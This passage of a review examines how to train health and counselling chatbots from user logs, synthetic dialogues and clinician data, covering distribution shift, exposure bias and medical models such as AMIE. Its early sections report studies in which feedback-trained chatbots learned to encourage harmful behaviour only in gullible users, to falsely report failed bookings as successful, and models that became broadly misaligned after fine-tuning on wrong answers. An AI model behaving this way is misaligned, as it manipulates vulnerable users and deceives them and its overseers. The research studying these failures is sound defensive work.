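A model can also learn to please different users in different ways. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its own replies. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs, theft or violence, and another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied the ratings.

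When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage them. The researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Background descriptions implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users were independent and rewarded appropriate advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while advising the rest appropriately. It could still tell the groups apart when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

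Developers could easily miss this. If they read 50 conversations chosen at random, there is about a 36% chance that none would come from the 2% (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried remedies that were only partly effective. Adding ordinary safety data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations often helped, although the trained model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that got through. In a ticket-booking setting, a chatbot had learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. After filtering, it stopped making this false claim and instead tried to talk users out of travelling.

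The experiment involved no real people, and the researchers created simulated users who would reward harm, so it cannot show how many real users would do the same. It does show that even a very small number could be enough to cause the problem, and that a good average rating would not rule it out.

### How real users rate disempowering conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025 to see whether real users reward harmful replies. They classified an interaction as potentially disempowering if it could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's values with Claude's judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of these received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

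Conversations received fewer thumbs-up ratings than average when users noticed the harm. Some users, for example, sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

These ratings do not prove that users prefer disempowering replies. Each rating covered a whole conversation, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts and used the model to select the best. Stronger selection did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies, so a standard preference model may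 do little to correct the problem.

The choice of raters seems to matter a great deal. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took how often people preferred the more validating of two replies and subtracted how often they preferred the less validating one. The overall difference was small in all three datasets, between 1.5 and 10.6 percentage points, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. The datasets differed more when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured validating these claims by 23.4 points, while annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, slightly favoured the less validating replies, by 2.3 points.

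The difference between raters was larger in high-stakes conversations. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for validation rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones. Among crowdworkers who rated replies for Anthropic, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The datasets contain different questions and replies, so differences between raters may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is a good reason to have someone other than the user judge replies in sensitive domains. The Community Alignment annotators weren't clinicians, so avoiding the worst bias may not require expensive experts.

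### How incorrect medical answers affect other behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong answers in one field, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied it at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, with correct, subtly incorrect and obviously incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and tested it on 44 prompts, many of them unrelated to the training subject.

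Models trained on incorrect answers, including incorrect health answers, became broadly misaligned, meaning that they showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. For example, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on correct answers did not have this effect. Subtly wrong answers, which reviewers are most likely to miss, were slightly more harmful on average than absurd ones.

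The researchers then mixed correct and subtly incorrect health answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers, or 1,500, were wrong. The researchers had earlier found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was associated with toxic characters and could produce misaligned replies when artificially strengthened. This pattern was already more active when 5% of the answers were wrong, which gave a warning while the model still passed the behavioural tests. Wang and colleagues point out that other kinds of data poisoning work with much smaller shares, so 25% is not a safe limit.

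*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that, in one model, a fixed amount of bad data had a stronger effect when it was spread over more subjects. A few wrong answers in each medical specialty may therefore be no safer than many in one.

Wang and colleagues reversed most of the misalignment in a model trained on insecure computer code by fine-tuning it on about 120 correct examples. Misaligned replies fell to 0.1% after training on secure code and 0.5% after training on correct health answers. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal even after longer retraining. The researchers did not try this on the model trained on incorrect health answers, so the same number of examples might not repair it.

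Ordinary logs should be less dangerous than these datasets, because Wang and colleagues deliberately generated the wrong answers, while most errors in a log are unintentional and scattered among good replies. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial requests and replies based on the same documents did. A chatbot log also consists of requests and model-written replies, so its format does not reduce the risk.

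### What expert relabelling can fix

Expert review can prevent several of these failures. A clinician can correct a wrong dose before the model is trained on it, and can mark a refusal as correct even if the user complained. Clinicians can also rate replies in place of users, although they will disagree about some. If they read the user's next message, they can judge whether the user is correcting a misunderstanding or resents good advice. *WildReward*'s 572 corrections show that relabelling a small amount of data can have a large effect, but also why reviewers should check for unnecessary refusals of harmless requests.

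However, reviewers can judge only what the log contains. About 30% of WildFeedback conversations have no follow-up message, and a user who leaves could be satisfied, offended or in danger. A log also rarely shows what someone did after taking the chatbot's advice. Reviewers can miss harm that develops over 50 exchanges if they see only a training example with five messages of history, so clinicians would need to read at least some conversations in full.

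Careful labels also don't guarantee that the trained model will behave well. If a reward model is trained on clinicians' ratings, the chatbot may still learn to give replies that score well for the wrong reasons, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did after filtering. Clinicians could therefore test the trained model by sending it the same question from two invented users, one independent and one who says that only the chatbot understands them, and checking whether the second gets worse advice.

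## Testing whether training dialogues match real use

A chatbot can learn its training dialogues well and still do badly with real users, because their conversations differ from the ones it was trained on. This difference, called distribution shift, has three main causes in dialogue. First, users may say things that the training dialogues lack. Second, the dialogues may come from another medium, such as transcribed speech for a chatbot that people type to. Third, the model has to continue from its own replies in use, but in training it continues from the replies in the dialogues, a problem called exposure bias. A team should test for each cause separately, because training on more real user messages would help with the first but do little for the third.

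### What users say

The simplest test is to train a classifier to distinguish the training dialogues from real logs. A team could take 1,000 of each, and should match them by subject. Otherwise the classifier could succeed just because clinicians deliberately wrote more emergencies. The team would then remove the assistant's replies, train the classifier on 1,600 of the conversations and test it on the other 400. If the two sources were indistinguishable, the classifier would be right about 45% to 55% of the time.

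A high score shows that the sources differ, but not that the difference matters. The classifier may rely on typing errors, which a modern model handles easily. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, developed a more informative test. They used it on simulated users, which are language models that play the user. A language model first describes how the user behaves in each conversation, including how they make requests, give background and react to replies. Software then groups similar descriptions into 500 clusters, and the researchers compare how often real and simulated users fall into each one. One of their measures is

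KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) · log [ P(c) / Q(c) ]

Here P(c) is the share of real conversations in cluster c, and Q(c) is the share of simulated conversations, or of training dialogues if a team adapts the test to check its training data. Suppose that 60% of real users leave out important details, 20% give them all and 20% argue, while the shares in a clinician-written set are 25%, 70% and 5%. The three terms are 0.53, −0.25 and 0.28, for a total of 0.55. The positive terms correspond to what the team needs to add, which here is more users who leave out details or argue. Swapping P and Q gives a measure that is high when the training set contains behaviour that real users rarely show.

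These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline, so Mehri and colleagues matched each real conversation with another real user's conversation about a similar goal. On a symmetric version of the measure, the two real groups differed by 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest general-purpose model, differed from real users by 0.246 and 0.466. When the researchers compared the raw text instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked misleadingly close to real users because the conversations shared so much vocabulary. A team with only a few hundred dialogues would have to use far fewer than 500 clusters, but this should be workable because the simulators ranked in nearly the same order with 50.

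*CounselTraj* (Qi and Inaba, 2026) compared synthetic counselling dialogues with ones that people had acted out. The synthetic sets averaged between 6 and 18 exchanges per dialogue, and the human ones about 36. In KokoroChat, clients begin with short messages, say more as the session develops, and say less again towards the end. Synthetic clients tend to explain everything at the start. They also give fewer short answers, report feeling better more often and ask for advice more readily.

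One dataset in this comparison, PsyDial, keeps real counsellors' replies but replaces the clients' messages with generated ones to protect privacy. Its clients behave like synthetic clients. A team that uses a language model to rewrite its logs for privacy could therefore lose much of the real client behaviour that made the logs worth collecting.

Counsellors play the clients in KokoroChat, and the clients in AnnoMI, the other human dataset, appear in professional demonstrations. The comparison is good evidence that role players behave more naturally than language models, but it cannot show that they behave like people in distress.

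*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared synthetic dialogues with ESConv, a collection of 1,300 chats between help-seekers and trained peer supporters. In both, distress usually fell by the end. The researchers then measured how much knowing the helper's strategy improved predictions of the client's next level of distress, compared with predictions from the current level alone. They compared turns only within the same fifth of a conversation. Otherwise, a helper who always gives advice late and a client who always improves late would seem to be responding to each other, even if both changes depended only on how far the conversation had progressed.

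Synthetic clients responded less realistically to what the counsellor had just said. Changing the prompts made the timing of recovery more realistic but did not fully fix this problem. A model trained on such dialogues might learn that clients feel better after 15 exchanges without learning which replies help. The result depends on labels from a language model, and peer supporters are neither counsellors nor chatbots. Still, reviewers would easily miss this fault if they judged one reply at a time.

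Reviewers can also look for signs that a client is invented. *PatientAct* (2026) lists several, such as repeating the therapist's language, explaining one's own psychology too well, or moving neatly from problem to insight to plan in one session. *Feel the Difference?* (2025) compared real and generated sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy and found that emotions varied more in the real sessions, though speakers expressed them with more restraint. Commissioned dialogues could have the same faults, especially if one clinician wrote both sides.

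### Speech and text

People speak differently from how they type, and a good spoken reply may not work in text. "Mm-hmm" shows a client that their therapist is listening, but it was useless when an early version of Therabot typed it. Typed conversations between two people also differ from conversations with a chatbot. KokoroChat's sessions average 91 messages but only about 36 exchanges, so roughly 20 messages per session follow another from the same person. A chatbot normally answers every message, so the team would have to merge these consecutive messages before training.

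To test the effect of the medium, a team has to keep the content the same. It could train one model on therapy transcripts as recorded and another on the same transcripts rewritten as typed chat, then have clinicians compare the two models' replies without knowing which is which. For a voice product, actors could read 200 typed questions aloud, and the team would give the model both the original text and the speech recogniser's transcript. If the recogniser turns "Lasix", a heart drug, into "lay six", the model may give worse advice on a question it would have answered correctly from the typed text.

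Mukherjee and colleagues had to deal with these errors in Polaris, which works by phone. They say that drug names and lab values are particularly hard to transcribe, and that pauses, interruptions and reply length strongly affect how people experience a call. A written dialogue gives the model no practice with any of these unless the writer adds them.

### How small errors grow over a conversation

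Exposure bias matters more in long conversations, because each reply is another chance to go wrong. If the chance of departing from what the expert would do is ε at each turn, and turns are independent, the chance of at least one departure in T turns is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

With ε = 1% and T = 40, this is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%. The harm from a departure depends on whether the model recovers. The table compares a model that recovers in its next reply with one that never recovers.

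| Turns | Chance of at least one departure | Average turns off course, immediate recovery | Average turns off course, no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 33% | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| 80 | 55% | 0.8 | 25.3 |

If the model does not recover from a mistake, doubling the conversation from 40 to 80 turns more than triples the damage. The model could fail to recover because the conversation no longer resembles its training data. For example, if it wrongly treats a complaint about a job as a suicide threat, the user may become annoyed, and dialogues written by a clinician may contain no annoyed users.

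Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give general versions of these results for any system that learns a sequence of actions from an expert. Let J be the expected total cost of a conversation, where each turn costs between 0 and 1. For a model that only copies the expert,

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Here ε is the model's error rate in conversations that the expert conducted. With a conversation length of T = 40 and ε = 1%, the model's total penalty could exceed the expert's by up to 16. This is a worst case, but in some problems the penalty does grow with the square of the length.

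The second result applies when the model has an error rate of ε in its own conversations:

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

The number u is the most that one wrong reply can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If u is 2, the limit in the same example falls from 16 to 0.8. The two error rates are not directly comparable, though, because a model may make more mistakes in its own conversations.

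Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), aims for this second situation:

1. Train a model on the expert's conversations.
2. Let the model hold conversations of its own.
3. Have the expert write what they would have done at each point the model reached.
4. Add these corrections to all the earlier data, train again and repeat.

The proof assumes many rounds of correction and a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks don't have. For sensitive domains, it matters more that u is small. A clinician can usually fix a clumsy question in the next message. But if the user has closed the window or already taken the wrong dose, nobody can undo the mistake, u may be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

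### Whether copying is as bad as it looks

Later work suggests that the T² bound is too pessimistic about how language models train. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed copying with log loss, which is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning. Under their assumptions, the extra cost is at most roughly

R · log|Π| / n

where n is the number of expert conversations, R is the largest possible total cost of one conversation, and |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce. The length T appears only through R. If every turn can cost up to 1, then R = T and the extra cost grows in proportion to the length, not its square.

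This doesn't contradict Ross and colleagues. Log loss adds up the errors over a whole conversation, so with enough examples the chance of any departure becomes small regardless of conversation length. If a team trained on the same number of conversations but made each one twice as long, the guaranteed error rate per turn would halve, so T²ε would only double. Under these assumptions, having experts correct the model's own conversations has no general advantage over copying, although Foster and colleagues still expect correction to help with particular problems.

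Foster and colleagues' best result may not apply to clinicians, because it assumes an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and OpenAI's experts disagreed on about a quarter of replies. For experts who vary, the number of conversations needed can again grow with the square of conversation length, unless each reply has only a small effect on the outcome.

The model must also be able to reproduce the expert's behaviour. A clinician who invented the patient knows what the patient is hiding, and the model cannot reproduce questions that depend on that knowledge. Rohatgi and Block (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when no available model can match the expert, next-token prediction amplifies errors as sequences get longer.

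Experiments by Foster and colleagues suggest the same. Sequence length made little difference when a model copied a simulated walker or an Atari player, but it mattered when the model had to close brackets in the right order, where longer sequences are harder to track. Counselling is probably closer to the bracket task, because a reply at turn 40 may depend on something the user mentioned at turn 3.

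### Scoring replies by turn number

A team can test its own model for exposure bias. Actors hold 40-turn conversations with the model, and clinicians score its replies at turns 5, 10, 20 and 40. The team then gives the same model expert-written dialogues up to each of those turns, has it write only the next reply, and has clinicians score those replies too. If the share of acceptable replies falls from 92% to 78% in the model's own conversations but only to 90% after expert turns, exposure bias is the likely cause. If it falls equally in both, the model has trouble with long conversations in general.

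The team should compare early and late replies from the same conversations. If the early scores also include short conversations, those that users left after a bad reply will lower the early scores and hide any decline in quality as conversations go on.

Mukherjee and colleagues report exposure bias in Polaris, even though they had trained it on varied scripts and conditions. The model gave similar replies throughout a call, repeated itself more and performed poorly in situations its training had not covered. To reduce this, they trained the model for a few steps, had it generate replies to a sample of the training prompts, added those replies to the original data and trained it again. The words of each reply were chosen partly at random so that the training examples would be more varied.

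Polaris doesn't report how much training on the model's own replies helped. These replies are easy to produce, but without a reviewer the model may learn to repeat its own mistakes. In Polaris's other step, nurses rewrote the model's poor replies during calls with actors. This is closer to DAgger and gives the model a correct way to continue, so it is safer for conversations about suicide or medicines.

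### The Oxford study of people using medical chatbots

A model can also fail because people don't give it the information it needs or don't act on its answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised study with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and agreed on the right action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

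The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. They also gave the models the full scenarios directly, and later replaced the participants with simulated patients.

| | Models given the full scenario | People using the models | Simulated patients using the models |
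|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | 60.7% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | 57.3% |

People who used chatbots chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, so their omissions account for about 26 percentage points of the fall in accuracy. At least another 34 points were lost because people left the condition out of their final answers. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the first message was incomplete in 16. Users supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were not very good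 at choosing between them. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one chatbot reply recommended emergency care and the other told the user to lie down in a dark room.

The simulated patients would have misled a developer about which scenarios went well with people, as well as about the average score. Bean and colleagues checked whether scenarios that went well with simulated patients also went well with people. A regression coefficient of 1 would mean that each extra percentage point with simulated patients came with an extra point with people, and 0 would mean no relationship. The coefficients were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a course of action, and −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming a condition. The simulated patients' choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or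 all ten chose the wrong one.

The participants were acting out a scenario, which could have affected the results in either direction. Someone with a real headache can answer any question about it and has more reason to take care, but may also be frightened or confused. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024 and published the study in February 2026, and current models are much stronger than the ones they tested. A newer model might ask for the missing symptoms and give one clear recommendation. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better benchmark scores will lead to better results with people, so a developer would have to repeat the test with newer models.

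The study compared ways of testing models, not training them, but it is still relevant to training data because a clinician's complete account of a patient resembles the full scenario that the models handled well. A model trained only on complete accounts gets little practice at finding out what a user has left unsaid.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Developers use simulated users because they are cheap and easy to run thousands of times. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. People wrote short messages 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o as a simulated user. They were polite in 15.3% of messages, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. Simulated users gave names, order numbers and dates all at once. When the agent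 made a mistake, they tended to try another approach politely, while people complained.

This made the tasks easier for the agent, which succeeded on 63.6% of them with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated users. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. In a small trial, the researchers based the simulator's prompt on their findings about how people behave. Some features became more realistic and others less so, and the simulator's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

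Training a model specifically to play users has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues tested four such models, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2 for similarity to people, while the best general-purpose model scored 76.0. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, had more success with a model trained on real conversations and users' own explanations of why they sent each message. They also had it practise 13 difficult behaviours, such as gradually changing a request or refusing to clarify it. They report that an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with real users and on 82.4–84.4% when leading general-purpose models played the user. With purpose-built simulators, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 points of its rate with real users.

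Zhou and colleagues reported the same human figure, but their agent used the older GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, some of the gap may come from the better agent rather than the easier users.

Customer service conversations differ greatly from conversations about suicide, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to clinical settings. The error is still worrying because it can make a chatbot look better than it is. If a simulated patient volunteers that they have stopped taking their lithium, the chatbot appears good at discovering this even if it never asks. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing systems broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. A health team could do the same and include the scenarios where missing a detail would be most dangerous.

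### What logs do not fix

Training on logs reduces the first mismatch, but a log records how users responded to a particular earlier model. Suppose the old chatbot answered every report of a headache with five possible causes, and users typically asked about one of them. If the new chatbot asks whether the headache came on suddenly, the user will answer that question, and the old logs may contain no such answers.

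First messages should change less than later ones, because the user writes them before seeing a reply. They can still change as people learn what a chatbot is good for. Users who find that a chatbot ignores half of a long message will write shorter ones, and may keep doing so for a while after the model improves.

A team can check this by giving the new model to a small random share of users while the rest keep the old one. The team then applies Mehri and colleagues' comparison to the two groups' first messages and, separately, to their fifth messages. If the first messages match but the fifth don't, the old logs are still a good source of opening questions, but the team needs new conversations for the later turns. Clinicians can correct the new model's replies in those conversations, which also helps train it to recover from its own mistakes.

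Even recent logs don't show what users were thinking. Phan and colleagues point out that people rarely write down why they sent a message or how they took the reply. A user who answers "ok thanks" after a chatbot suggests a crisis line may intend to call it, or may have decided not to mention suicide again. To find out which, a team would have to ask some users afterwards, with their consent.

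## Evidence from medical models

Several teams have trained medical chatbots on large collections of real consultations, usually mixed with synthetic dialogue. In most of these collections, patients typed their questions to a doctor on a website, which is closer to chatbot use than a recorded clinic visit is. It is hard to tell which source of data works better because the teams usually changed the model, the training method and the data at once.

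### Models trained on online consultations

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDoctor*, fine-tuned Meta's small LLaMA-7B model on about 100,000 conversations from HealthCareMagic, a website where patients consult doctors. They wanted real questions because patients describe their symptoms casually, and they expected generated questions to be too specific and too similar. They discarded very short conversations and replies that contained errors. They also corrected the grammar with software, which may have removed some of the casual wording they wanted.

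Li and colleagues tested ChatDoctor on about 10,000 conversations from another website, iCliniq, measuring how closely each reply matched the meaning of the iCliniq doctor's reply. ChatDoctor averaged 0.845 and ChatGPT 0.841. Style alone could explain such a small difference, because ChatDoctor had learned from online doctors and the test gave higher scores to replies that resembled an online doctor's. In one example, a patient who had been lifting weights had sharp back pain when breathing. The iCliniq doctor suspected a muscle strain, but told the patient to get help immediately if the pain significantly disturbed their breathing. ChatDoctor also suggested a strain but left out the warning, while ChatGPT recommended urgent care. Li and colleagues point out that ChatDoctor's answer was closer to the doctor's, but a clinician grading for safety might have preferred ChatGPT's.

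Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor*, came closer to a direct comparison of real and generated data. They trained a Chinese medical model on both:

| | From doctors | From ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions with answers | 69,768 | 61,400 |
| Conversations | 25,986 | 68,888 |

Zhang and colleagues generated conversations by having one copy of ChatGPT play a doctor and another play a patient, using real cases. The real doctors' replies were often short and informal because the doctors had little time, so the researchers had a language model rewrite them in more detail and a gentler tone.

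The researchers also trained one version only on the doctors' data and another only on ChatGPT's. In one example, a patient had small blisters on the hands and peeling fingers. The version trained on doctors' data suggested eczema or contact dermatitis, then asked whether the blisters itched and whether the skin had changed anywhere else. The version trained on ChatGPT's data suggested eczema, recommended a hospital visit and listed five ways to relieve the symptoms, but asked no questions.

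This difference is plausible, and it matters if users leave out details. However, Zhang and colleagues give only sample replies for this comparison, not scores. The language model that rewrote doctors' answers was prompted to ask for more information if it could not make a diagnosis, so some of the questions may have come from the prompt rather than from doctors. The prompt for ChatGPT's own answers contained a similar instruction, though, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

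Training on both sources did not reliably preserve the doctors' habit of asking questions. The reply to the patient with blisters from a version trained on both contained no questions, perhaps because more of its data came from ChatGPT. The questions returned after reinforcement learning, with rewards from a language model that had compared replies with the real doctor's answer. The doctors' answers may therefore have been more useful as a grading standard than as demonstrations, though one example is weak evidence. The finished model's reply also wrongly gave a virus as the cause of this kind of eczema.

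Physicians preferred the finished model to ChatGPT in 29 of 50 consultations, a result that could easily be due to chance. On 100 single questions, they preferred GPT-4 to the model 89.5% of the time. Even in 2023, a stronger general model could beat a small one trained on tens of thousands of real consultations.

### Rewriting doctors' replies

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) dealt with terse replies in the same way for *Zhongjing*, another Chinese model. They collected about 70,000 real multi-turn conversations covering 14 hospital departments. They kept the patients' varied questions but used GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the doctors' replies a uniform, professional and friendly style. They also expanded some very short exchanges into longer conversations, so some of the later turns in this "real" dataset are probably synthetic.

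Rewriting real doctors' replies is attractive because they are plentiful but brief. *Customizing Large Language Models for Business Context*, for example, draws on more than 1.5 million consultation records (2023) from Chunyu Doctor, a Chinese platform. But a language model that turns one line of advice into a paragraph has to add material the doctor never saw. Yang and colleagues used a database of medical facts to help filter out poor examples. A developer could also have clinicians check a sample of the rewritten replies against the originals, since training on incorrect medical answers can damage a model's behaviour on other subjects too.

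Yang and colleagues conclude that training on generated data leads to poor performance, because Zhongjing clearly beat DoctorGLM, an earlier Chinese model that they say relied too heavily on such data. The comparison is weak evidence for this. Zhongjing had about twice as many parameters, a different base model, and extra medical pre-training and reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues also list several collections of real consultations among DoctorGLM's training data. One of the two test sets came from the same collection as Zhongjing's own training conversations, which would have given it an advantage.

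Yang and colleagues have better evidence on expert feedback. Six medical postgraduates and physicians ranked the model's replies, producing 20,000 ranked items, and another medical expert settled disagreements. If all four candidate replies to a question were wrong, the team replaced them with an admission that the model didn't know. They then compared the model with and without reinforcement learning on these rankings. This training mainly made replies safer and longer, and had less effect on fluency and professionalism. Since every version had already trained on the rewritten consultations, this suggests that expert judgement added something the consultations had not. The team did not test whether dialogues written by the same experts would have added as much.

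### AMIE's transcripts and self-play

Google trained AMIE on recorded clinic visits instead of typed consultations. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, a fine-tuned version of the language model PaLM 2. The archive of visits held 98,919 transcripts from more than 1,000 American clinicians over ten years. It covered 168 conditions and reasons for visiting, and the conversations averaged about 150 turns, counting both speakers. The training set also included medical exam questions and 320 pieces of writing by clinicians and other experts. These were texts such as worked solutions and summaries of patients' notes, and none was a dialogue.

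Tu and colleagues thought the transcripts covered too few of the conditions a doctor might see and were noisy, with slang, sarcasm, interruptions and references that only people in the room could follow. They therefore added simulated dialogues in an online chat setting. Each round of simulation produced 11,686 dialogues about 5,230 conditions, with four dialogues for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 rarer ones. The dialogues averaged about 21 turns. The simulation covered far more conditions than the transcripts, but the transcripts had nearly 600 visits per condition or reason for visit on average, so they were much better for showing how patients with the same illness differ.

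AMIE generated these dialogues through what the team calls self-play, because copies of the same model played every part. The inner loop improved individual dialogues:

1. The system searched the web for the typical patients, symptoms and treatment of a condition, and AMIE wrote a patient profile from the results.
2. One copy of AMIE played the patient described in the profile. Another played a doctor who knew nothing about the patient, and a third decided when the conversation was over.
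3. A fourth copy acted as a critic. It knew the correct diagnosis and judged whether the doctor was empathetic, asked no more than one or two questions at a time, and gathered enough information to narrow down the possibilities.
4. The doctor held the consultation again from the beginning, using the critic's advice. The team repeated this improvement step twice.

The outer loop added the improved dialogues to the training data for the next version of AMIE, which then generated new dialogues in the same way.

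The inner loop gives the simulated doctor more help than a real doctor would have. On its second attempt, it has its earlier conversation with the patient and advice from a critic with access to the diagnosis. It may therefore ask the decisive question sooner than a doctor meeting the patient for the first time could. The simulation also required every consultation to reach a diagnosis and a plan, which Tu and colleagues admit is unrealistic for some conditions, especially in a text chat.

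Tu and colleagues tested whether the critic improved the dialogues, and an automatic rater preferred the revised dialogues more often than the originals. The rater was also AMIE, the same model that had played the patient, the doctor and the critic. Its ratings generally agreed with specialists' ratings on other conversations, but this test could not show whether training on the revised dialogues made AMIE better with people.

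The team trained AMIE to predict only a sample of turns from each dialogue, an average of three from the doctor and three from the patient. These six turns are 4% of a 150-turn transcript but about 28% of a 21-turn simulated dialogue. If training used every dialogue equally often, the 89,027 training transcripts would supply about 267,000 doctor turns, compared with 35,000 from each round of simulation. The number of dialogues alone therefore gives a poor idea of what AMIE learned from. Because AMIE also trained on patient turns, it could learn partly from real patients how to play the patients in its own simulation.

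### What the trial with actors could show

Tu and colleagues then compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians in text consultations. Twenty trained actors played patients in 149 scenarios from Canada, India and the UK. Each simulated patient had one conversation with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order, without being told which was which. AMIE diagnosed the conditions more accurately than the physicians. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 24 of 26.

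The trial did not show how much the transcripts and the simulated dialogues each contributed to AMIE's performance. That would have required at least two more versions of AMIE, one trained without the transcripts and one without the simulated dialogues. The strength of PaLM 2 may also have affected the results, as may the reasoning procedure in which AMIE summarised the case, drafted a reply and revised it before sending. The physicians were also unused to consulting by text chat, which probably lowered their scores.

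Tu and colleagues also gave AMIE the physicians' conversations and asked it for diagnoses. Its diagnoses were about as accurate as those it made from its own conversations, and more accurate than the physicians'. AMIE therefore seems to have been about as good as the physicians at gathering information and better at interpreting it. Training on conversations should mainly improve how well a model gathers information. AMIE's better interpretation could easily have come from PaLM 2's general knowledge, the exam questions or the reasoning procedure.

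Tu and colleagues also warn that actors may describe symptoms in a more structured way than real patients do. The trial excluded psychiatry and paediatrics, so it provides no evidence about suicidal or delusional users or about children.

### Simulated patients built from real records

More recent medical models are trained with simulated patients built from real cases. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a Chinese model with 32 billion parameters that was trained partly by having it question a simulated patient. The simulator drew on de-identified medical records and records of doctor–patient conversations. The developers added a personality type and a social background, so a patient short of money might resist an expensive treatment. This method keeps the medical facts of real cases without teaching the model to imitate doctors' hurried replies.

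The simulator had to be small enough to run throughout training, and the mistakes of small simulators would have made the doctor's job too easy or impossible. These simulators volunteered information nobody had asked for, contradicted their own records, and ended conversations too early or not at all. The developers used separate components to play the character, check facts and decide when to stop. They also discarded conversations in which the patient repeated itself or began to act as the doctor. They tested whether the simulator stuck to its medical record and personality, and whether it avoided revealing irrelevant private details. These tests did not measure whether it behaved like a real patient, which the developers could have checked by comparing it with the real conversations they held.

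Experts set the grading standard by choosing criteria for example cases and giving each a weight between −10 and 10. A language model then expanded these examples into a larger set, and the developers trained another model to write criteria for each new conversation. In a check on 100 cases, its criteria matched the experts' 92.7% of the time. The check was lenient because two criteria counted as matching if they assessed the same general quality, as judged by GPT-4.1.

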